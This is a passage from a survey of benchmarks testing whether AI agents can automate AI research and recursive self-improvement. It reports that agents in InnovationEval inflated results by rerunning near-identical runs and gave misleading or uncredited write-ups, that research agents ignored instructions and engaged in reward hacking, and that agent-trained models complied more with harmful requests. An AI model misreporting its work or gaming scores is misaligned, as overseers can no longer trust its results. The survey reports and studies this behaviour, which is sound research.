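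The evaluation used 20 benchmarks and a blind vote. Visitors to a conference and a website asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one. The table ranks the agents by the human ratings of the models they trained, adjusted statistically for answer length and formatting. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Benchmark progress is the share of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's official version that the trained model closed, measured as the median over 12 benchmarks.

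| Agent | GPU-hours used | Benchmark progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
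| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA's official version | – | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, and after an adjustment for style, people rated the best one level with NVIDIA's model. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's model led by 1,182 to 1,161. NVIDIA's model also ran with its reasoning mode switched off, which made it more comparable to the agents' models but probably weakened it. The agents' result is much stronger than the early PostTrainBench scores, though these agents were newer and had a hundred times as much computing power for each model.

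People can rank a model low even when it has the best score on a benchmark. The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, the best of the ten and far above the 21.7% of NVIDIA's official version, but people ranked it eighth. Muse had trained it on long chains of reasoning, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the space allowed, so the arena had to ask for a final reply. Across the ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). The agreement was closest on tests of chat, scientific programming, graduate-level science and hard reasoning, while the correlation for AIME was 0.10.

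Some benchmark scores were misleadingly low. Step 5 Preview's model scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the GPQA questions, but it left out the required final line in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. The score is therefore a poor measure of its scientific knowledge.

Some models became less safe because the instructions from Huang and colleagues did not mention safety. The researchers used the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure how much useful help each model gave with harmful requests. The base model scored 16.9, where lower is safer. The models trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4 respectively. The higher scores are partly a side effect of competence, since the base model's answers were seldom coherent enough to be useful. But NVIDIA's version refused 99% of the harmful requests, while these three refused between 54% and 64%.

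The longer project also tested skills that a ten-hour run on one processor barely tests. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before writing its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited more than 30 hours in the queue. Step 5 Preview cancelled the job that produced its best checkpoint and had to submit a weaker one, because the platform accepted only completed jobs. People kept the cluster running throughout and at one point had to limit memory reservations because the agents' requests were leaving processors idle.

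More computing did not reliably produce a better model. People rated Gemini 3.8 Flash's model above those of Muse Spark and DeepSeek, although Gemini used 19 GPU-hours and the other two used about 1,000 each. Gemini stopped after 12 hours, once its model had answered 59 of 60 questions on a test Gemini had written. Stopping so early on so little evidence looks like poor judgement.

### Learning from users' votes

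Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the conversations and votes that involved its own model, with three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve it. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models moved closer in rating to NVIDIA's official version, the common reference, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points, and the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks.

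Length explains part of this. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write more. DeepSeek's model, which had come last, improved by 172 points as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its 61-token answers may well have left out things people wanted, and the ratings already adjust for length, so the gain wasn't merely a reward for padding. Models could also improve without writing more. Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, and GPT-6 Astra's stayed level with NVIDIA's while its answers became 40% shorter. Astra's benchmark progress also rose, from 76% to 87%.

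The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 points with voters, so it would have counted as a success on votes alone. But it lost 18 points of benchmark progress, and its score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

No agents got the three extra days without the votes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra time. Each agent also ran only once. As in the Vals post-training task, the agents were improving a separate, smaller model rather than themselves.

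### Training from scratch

In pre-training, the agent starts with random weights instead of adjusting a finished model. Full-scale runs cost too much for a benchmark, so designers use small ones. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means that it typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 4%. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 minutes.

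*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned that history of small improvements into 19 tasks for agents. In each task, an agent receives the program behind one record, with or without hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement. According to Rank and colleagues, even with hints the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up.

More recent agents have come much closer without hints. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models on a variant of the speedrun that counts training steps (updates of the model's weights) instead of time. Counting steps removes the advantage of faster code, so the result depends mainly on the design of the optimiser, the part of the training algorithm that determines how to change each weight. The agents had eight H200 processors and no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290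 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. OpenAI also tests its own models on a version of the speedrun.

Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, covering 82% of the distance to the human figure. Opus 5 covered 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. To guard against lucky runs, Prime Intellect accepted a result only if eight training runs on fixed random seeds beat the target by a set margin on average.

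These are each model's best results, though, not its typical ones. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising after 24 hours. Fable 5 took 8.7 days to reach its record and had covered 41% of the distance after the first day. Most other models had less time, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared all the models at equal time or an equal number of experiments.

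Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of errors in its own code. Opus 5 retuned a setting after other parts of the program had changed, and reached a new record. When a later change made two components of Kimi K3's previous record redundant, it deleted them. These agents reopened old decisions more readily than those Lim and colleagues studied in post-training. But most of the decisions they reopened concerned parts of one optimiser, which Lim and colleagues would class as execution, and the agents could quickly test each part and get a numerical result.

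None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning ingredients resembled published ones, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun would carry over to real model training. A method that saves steps can also make each step slower, so a run with fewer steps may not finish sooner.

Other tests let the agent make more of the design decisions. The pre-training task in *Singularity-Bench* gives the agent 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 processors and lets it choose the model's size and architecture. An agent that writes faster code or calculates at lower numerical precision can train a larger model in the same time. The human baseline is OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a published training recipe. The benchmark blocks internet access so that agents cannot fetch an existing solution.

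PreTrainBench, from December 2026, provides more hardware (16 H100s for 24 hours) and allows internet access. An agent can look up a published recipe and follow it, so a good result may owe little to its own ideas. Engineers reuse published recipes all the time, though, and an agent that can find one, adapt it to the hardware and keep 16 GPUs working for a day has done a real part of an AI company's job. Internet access is a more serious problem for the claim that agents can find better ways to train models, and blocking it is only a partial remedy. Prime Intellect's agents had no internet access, and their best ideas still matched the published literature, which the underlying models could have learned during their own training.

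## Can agents invent a training method or carry out open-ended research?

Following a published recipe, as PreTrainBench allows, only requires an agent to run a known method well. For recursive self-improvement, agents would also have to improve how models learn, for instance by writing a better loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), and decide which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Current agents can do some of both, but they do far better when they get a reliable score after each attempt than when they have to judge the quality of their work themselves.

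### Changing how a model learns

Each of the ten tasks in *AI4AI-Bench* starts from a research codebase that already contains a working algorithm. The algorithms come from different families, including reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 processor to rewrite the code, and it can test ideas on a quick, approximate metric. It then submits the code without any weights or notes. The evaluators run that code from the start for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with a program the agent could not consult. They run and score the original code in the same way, so any difference beyond chance comes from the agent's changes.

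On the benchmark's common scale, a score of 0 corresponds to a model with no information about the task, 0.1 to the result of the original code, and 1 to the best possible value of the metric. A submission that beats the original code scores 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the remaining distance it closes. In the pruning task, the code deletes weights from a finished model to make it smaller, and the metric is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The best possible perplexity is 1. The original code leaves the model at 53.4, and the best submissions lowered that to 13.0. The benchmark measures distance in perplexity on a logarithmic scale, so this improvement closes about 36% of the distance and scores 0.42.

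The designers tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. But 124 attempts (43%) scored below 0.1, the score for matching the code the agent started with. The mean is still above 0.1 because an attempt can score at most 0.1 below that baseline but up to 0.9 above it. Most of the gain above 0.1 came from two tasks, pruning and a reinforcement learning task, which averaged about 0.33 and 0.34. The other eight averaged about 0.12.

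The designers had a language model classify what the agents changed in each submission. Some changes affect only how a training run goes, such as its length, its learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. Others affect how the model learns, through its loss function, the feedback it gets, the rule for updating its weights or the data it trains on. Of the 263 submissions whose changes the language model could classify, 122 changed how the model learns. These averaged 0.226, and the other 141 averaged 0.126.

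Stronger models attempted such changes more often and might have scored higher anyway, so that gap does not measure the benefit of changing the algorithm. Without the reinforcement learning task, the gap also shrinks to 0.182 against 0.128. Raising the reasoning effort is closer to an experiment, since the model stays the same. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. Only the GPT-5.6 models had the lowest setting, but the mean score rose by about as much among those models alone.

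The successful changes were mostly good choices among existing methods. In the reinforcement learning task, a small model learns to solve puzzles on a board. The original code trains it to solve 17% of them, and several agents raised this to 100%. They generated large numbers of boards, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This is sensible, but it requires a program that can already solve the puzzle, and people often use reinforcement learning because they have no such program.

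In the pruning task, the original code removes weights only once. One agent added a round of training in which the pruned model recovered by imitating a better one. Its first attempt had produced a very high perplexity of 572, which it traced to code that overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning step read data from the last layer instead. Finding that fault took diagnostic skill. But training a pruned model by imitation is an established technique, so a score of 0.42 for using it is weak evidence that the agent could have thought of it.

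### Finding a method the agents had never seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention more directly. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training technique without internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI then compared their gains with those of a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen in training.

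That technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt gives the model little information beyond a low score. SDPO also gives the model feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and the model uses it to recalculate how probable each token should have been. Training then moves the model towards these better-informed predictions, so that it can make them without the feedback.

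Neither agent found anything comparable. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. But it made training much slower, and the existing method might also have improved if given the extra processor time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%.

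The agents' own write-ups made their research look better than it was. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms drew on. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate. Either way, anyone who uses such an agent for research has to check the experiments as well as read the report, which reduces the time saved.

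Models that had seen the published method also fell short. Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, abandoned it after several poor results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still did not match the published result.

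These later runs make the original failure harder to interpret. If an agent cannot fully reproduce a method it has been given, its failure to invent one cannot be due only to a lack of ideas. The target was also unusually demanding, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had already worked, and most attempts to invent a training method fail. Nobody knows how many research teams would have found something equally good with the same goal and 3,000 GPU-hours. The study shows that two leading agents could not invent a successful method when asked, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

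### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean the judgement needed to pick interesting problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results correctly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures only the last two. It separates judgement from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. An automatic monitor checks that the Researcher's descriptions do not leave research decisions to the Coder.

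The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they designed but did not use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small model. The languages count equally in the final score, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment gives every language the same share, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. The Researcher then has to decide whether so much repetition does harm, how strictly to filter each language, and which of these questions to test with the next few hours of computing.

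Human experts had the same Coder as the models and the same limits of 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours in all. The experts had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

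The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the amount of computing an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it matched experts' results with less than half the computing. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

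The multiplier can exaggerate small differences, because the run with the lower final score always counts as having used its full 40 hours. Suppose an expert and a model reach nearly the same score after 20 hours and then make no further progress. If the model finishes slightly ahead, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If it finishes slightly behind, its multiplier is 20/40, or 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this effect by averaging over eight tasks and six runs of each, but multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

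The figure for Opus 5.5 is also indirect. It comes from comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, the nearest reference point, and converting the result using Opus 5's standing against the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its multiplier.

The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, has doubled relative to the experts' results about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier used to grow at a similar rate but has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Recent models therefore reach a given standard much sooner than earlier ones did, but the best standard they can reach has kept rising at the old pace.

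Some of the improvement comes from persistence. Older models such as o1 often struggled to get beyond their first solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Fable 5.1's solution was still improving after 30 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

Models also got better at predicting the results of experiments, which matters because a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and asked for the next score. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows.

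The agents accounted for chance less well than the experts did. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom stopped an unpromising idea halfway.

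Jaffe and Sherburn found no major component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions from the models, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. They had Fable 5 search the literature and classify the submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Submissions from weak runs mostly followed an existing recipe with different settings, while those from strong runs mostly combined published components in a new way. A few from strong runs altered a component.

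This finding is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it seems, because the experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of those submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered a published component. Combining known ideas was evidently the best way for anyone to raise the score in 40 hours on a single processor. Because even the best experts don't need to invent anything on this benchmark, it cannot show whether an agent could.

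### Six days on an open question

All the tests so far had a metric to improve. In many research projects, nobody can say in advance which number would settle the question. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduced shadow evaluations, which test agents on such projects. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up or remember the answer. It investigates the question and writes its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original paper then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

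The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One examined the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other examined how to detect when a model for tables is given data unlike what it was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls, credits for graphics processors and full access to the web. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and could send its drafts to several automatic reviewers.

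The authors rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the paper on personas got 2, a "reject", and the paper on tables got 1, a "strong reject". One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that none there were useful.

The researchers found five weaknesses in the logs, including poor judgement of what counts as publishable research. The agents proposed hypotheses close to those the human authors started with, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the resulting failures as findings. They were also bad at abandoning approaches that were not working. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the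 first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.

Criticism did not help much, because the agents responded unimaginatively, by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Their own automatic reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

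The agents also used resources poorly and tended to drift from instructions. They left most of their budget for model calls unspent, even though they could see the balance and were encouraged to use it. They ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. Both papers also broke the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

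The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness but did not help with the research itself. Before seeing the results, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The reviewers also found a few minor results interesting, such as the personas project's finding that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally.

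The agents also did not misrepresent their experiments, unlike those in InnovationEval. They started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The difference may lie in the goal, since an agent that may report a negative result has less reason to repeat a run until it gets lucky than one that has to beat a number.

Two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail at open-ended research, or whether they would do better in other parts of the field. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about RSI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. They recruited collaborators with other views partly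 for that reason.

Conference reviewing is erratic, but scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are not borderline, and the agents' own reviewer also rejected the work. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, so neither Opus 4.8 nor its harness can be the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that no human researchers were tested under the same limits. The original authors had months, and a good researcher given six days might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper. Even then, the agents' decision to stop early with money left would still be a weakness.

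### Why the two results differ

AI looks better than experts at research judgement on TasteVal but poor in the shadow evaluations. The newer model used on TasteVal, Opus 5.5, explains little of the difference, because Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, also came close to the expert baseline on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. Separating research judgement from programming doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.8 still scored 0.80 when it did its own programming, as it had to in the shadow evaluations.

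A better explanation is the feedback. TasteVal's tasks produce a clean score, usually in under ten minutes, so an agent soon finds out if its idea is poor. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by withholding the metric and the validation data on four tasks. The goal stayed the same, but the agents had to guess what the final test would measure and build their own way of tracking progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, a drop of more than half for each. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had never faced this harder version.

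The agents in the shadow evaluations had no metric to work toward, not even a hidden one. They had to decide what would count as an answer, and their reviewers did not say which of many faults was fatal. If an agent dismisses a good idea after one weak experiment on TasteVal, the next score may prompt it to try again, but on an open question the same mistake can determine the rest of the project.

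TasteVal also continues until the agent has used up its processor time or its 120 hours, so an agent loses little if it decides too early that it has finished. To match TasteVal's baseline, an agent has to do as well as the best of a few experts who had five days, while an agent in the shadow evaluations had to produce something worth publishing. The two results are compatible because agents can be excellent at choosing experiments that raise a known score and still be bad at deciding what a project should try to show.

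Which result is more relevant to AI research at a leading company depends on how much of that research already has a reliable metric. Speeding up a training program has one, since anyone can time the program, but there is none for deciding whether a new kind of training is worth months of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* acknowledges that nobody knows how heavily progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

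### Choosing the question

People supplied the question in both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. A few other tests measure whether a model can recognise a good question. Anthropic's TASTE, which is unrelated to TasteVal, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 helped generate the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. The model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

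A model that did well on TASTE would have learned safety researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. Tests that have models rank finished papers have a different problem, because a model may remember which papers became influential. To score the choice of research question by the projects' results, researchers would have to carry out both projects in each pair, including the one most of them would have turned down.

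## Does any benchmark test the loop itself?

Almost every benchmark described so far tests a single step of self-improvement. An agent improves a small model or a program, the evaluators score the result, and nobody uses it to make the next improvement. *AI4AI-Bench*, for instance, is designed to measure one part of the process, the training algorithm, on its own. In the second stage of RSI Arena, the agents got another chance to improve their models, but the agents themselves did not change.

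There are practical reasons for stopping after one step. A model with 4 billion weights that has improved at school mathematics can't take over from the agent that trained it. Scores are also easier to compare when every agent starts from the same place, which is no longer true after one round of a real loop. Each extra round also adds expense and random variation. A few experiments have still run several rounds, and in some of them the improved system makes the next change. The experiments produced repeated gains, but none has shown that the gains grow from one round to the next.

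### What a second round would add

Suppose the first round raises a system's score by g points, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + gr^(n−1) = g(1 − r^n)/(1 − r), when r is not 1.

If r is below 1, this total approaches g/(1 − r) and never passes it. With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total that approaches 20. The first four rounds add 18.75 of those points. If r is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points and the total grows without limit. If r is 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 52 points.

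A one-round benchmark measures g, which places no constraint on r. A system with a first gain of 5 points and r = 1.2 would rank far behind the first example on such a benchmark, but would overtake it in the third round.

In real loops, the ratio can change from round to round, and on a test with a maximum of 100% the gains have to shrink eventually. The ratio also depends on both the improver's skill and the difficulty of what is left to improve, so gains can shrink while the improver gets better. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore defines "recursive gain" by comparing a system with the one that produced it. The successor has to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and reaching some fixed score more easily is not enough.

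*The Trinity* (2026) reports results that allow a rough estimate of r. Its agents went through four rounds of improvement with the underlying model fixed, and their average score on 28 training benchmarks rose from 39.1 to 73.2. The first round accounted for 24.7 of those 34.1 points, and for 15.6 of the 22.0 points gained on benchmarks outside the training set. If r was constant across rounds, it was about 0.3 in both cases, and all further rounds together would add less than half a point. The paper concludes that the loop sustains improvement. That is true of these four rounds, but the much smaller gains after the first suggest that the system is approaching its limit.

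### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a task, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the research agent's program. Each grade is the research agent's average score on hidden data across tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and harness design. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

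One of Weco AI's four requirements for the experiment was *repeated improvements* within the same run, since a single good rewrite could be a fluke. Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because noise alone would lead such a loop to accept about four of 99 useless changes on average.

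Each version also had to work within the same *fixed budget* for a given task, covering the cost of its model calls and of running its code, so it couldn't win by spending more.

The remaining two requirements were *transfer* to tasks not used in the selection and *a strong human-made comparison*. For the comparison, Weco AI used its own commercial research agent, developed over two years. That agent scored above six others on FML-bench, although the margins among the leaders were small relative to the error. The table shows results on four outside benchmarks, where higher is better. Version 47 is the best agent from the first half of the run, and version 85 is the final one.

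| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final version beat the starting agent on all four, so the loop found real improvements. The final version's lead over the human-made agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-bench are about the size of the error. The weather result comes from one task with three runs, and the human-made agent's results varied widely across those runs.

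Most of the gain on outside tests came by version 47. The ALE-Bench score had risen 177 points by then. It rose another 77 afterward, and the other three scores barely moved, even though the grade that AIDE² used for selection kept rising in the second half of the run.

The accepted rewrites were sensible engineering changes. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version alternates among five strategies and works from short summaries, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and so allowed more attempts within a fixed budget. On a separate set of tasks, the final version engaged in reward hacking in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the human-made one, although AIDE² had not selected for less reward hacking.

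The language models, the selection tasks, the rule for accepting a rewrite and, most importantly, the outer agent all stayed fixed. The research agent kept improving, but Weco AI's human-made outer agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the main run can't show whether a better research agent is also better at making such improvements.

Weco AI tested this separately with a swap test of the kind described earlier, which it calls an ignition test. Version 47 and the human-made agent each served as the outer agent for three runs of 50 steps, starting from version 47's program. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-made agent. Version 47 approached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-made agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. Weco AI calls the result inconclusive and says that a decisive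 test would cost too much.

Weco AI built AIDE², chose the tasks, supplied the human-made comparison and ran the tests. It published the inconclusive result as well as the favourable ones, and four of the benchmarks came from outside the company. Even so, the claim that AIDE² matches human engineering depends on how good Weco AI's own product is, because that product is the comparison. A repeat by another group, using another developer's agent, would be much stronger evidence.

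### When the improved system makes the next change

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each program contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. To measure the meta agent's skill, they hold it fixed, let it produce up to k new task agents, and record how much the best one outscores the starting task agent on a test. They call this improvement@k.

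The researchers took meta agents evolved on paper reviewing and robot training and moved them to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 attempts, the evolved meta agents produced a median gain of 0.630 in grading accuracy, while the original meta agent produced none. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the meta agent, which is what a swap test should establish.

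The gap is less impressive than it looks because the original task agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. A meta agent had to fix that before any grading ability could affect the score. The advantage also faded in longer runs. The system that started from evolved agents improved sooner, but after 200 attempts, with the meta agents free to keep changing, it reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

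*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents the environment that comes closest to testing the whole loop. The paper compares RSI-Env with five related systems and finds that in none of them does the updated system carry out the next round. In RSI-Env, Qwen3.8-27B starts with a minimal harness and has ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve itself. It may change its harness, its weights or both, and each accepted version takes over the work.

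In one run, the goal was to use knowledge more accurately. The agent first rewrote its harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88%. The two gains are equal, so r is exactly 1, but this estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. Each gain represents 15 of the 500 questions. If the middle score had been one point lower, r would have been 2, and if it had been one point higher, 0.5.

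The agent's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond also fell, from 65.2% to 53.0%, and the share of terminal tasks it could complete fell from 12.4% to 5.6%. An agent that is worse at science and at using a terminal may well be worse at the next round of research, whatever its score on factual questions. In a separate run where the agent could get feedback from SimpleQA itself, it finished at 65.6%, far below its starting score.

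*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls recursion structural if an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective if it leads to better successors on a comparable budget. The SimpleQA run was structurally recursive. To show that it was also effectively recursive, Qu and colleagues would have needed to give the original version the same second round and compare the outcomes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recommend continuing both versions in this way on matched budgets and reporting the total cost separately.

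### Why an agent's own score can mislead

A loop that produces many versions of an agent needs a way to choose which to build on. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The paper takes better scores on coding tests as a sign of greater capacity for self-improvement, because rewriting a program is itself a coding task.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper they first posted in October 2025, tested that assumption and found it unreliable. In their system each agent writes modified copies of itself, and the copies form a family tree. They borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score to expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

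CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every a′ in the clade of a.

Here U is the share of test tasks that an agent solves, and the formula assumes that the search picks its final agent by true performance. Nobody can know this value in advance, so they estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two descendants pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes 24, and its two descendants pass 30 and 33. A scores higher than B on its own, 60% to 48%, but B's clade (B and its descendants) scores higher than A's, 58% to 48%, so the search would be more likely to build on B.

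Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested how well each guide predicted the best score that an agent's descendants reached. On two coding benchmarks, the guides that earlier systems had derived from an agent's own performance correlated with that score at 0.27 to 0.44, while the clade estimate correlated at 0.78 and 0.63. The researchers left the branch with the best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise have included part of the outcome it was meant to predict.

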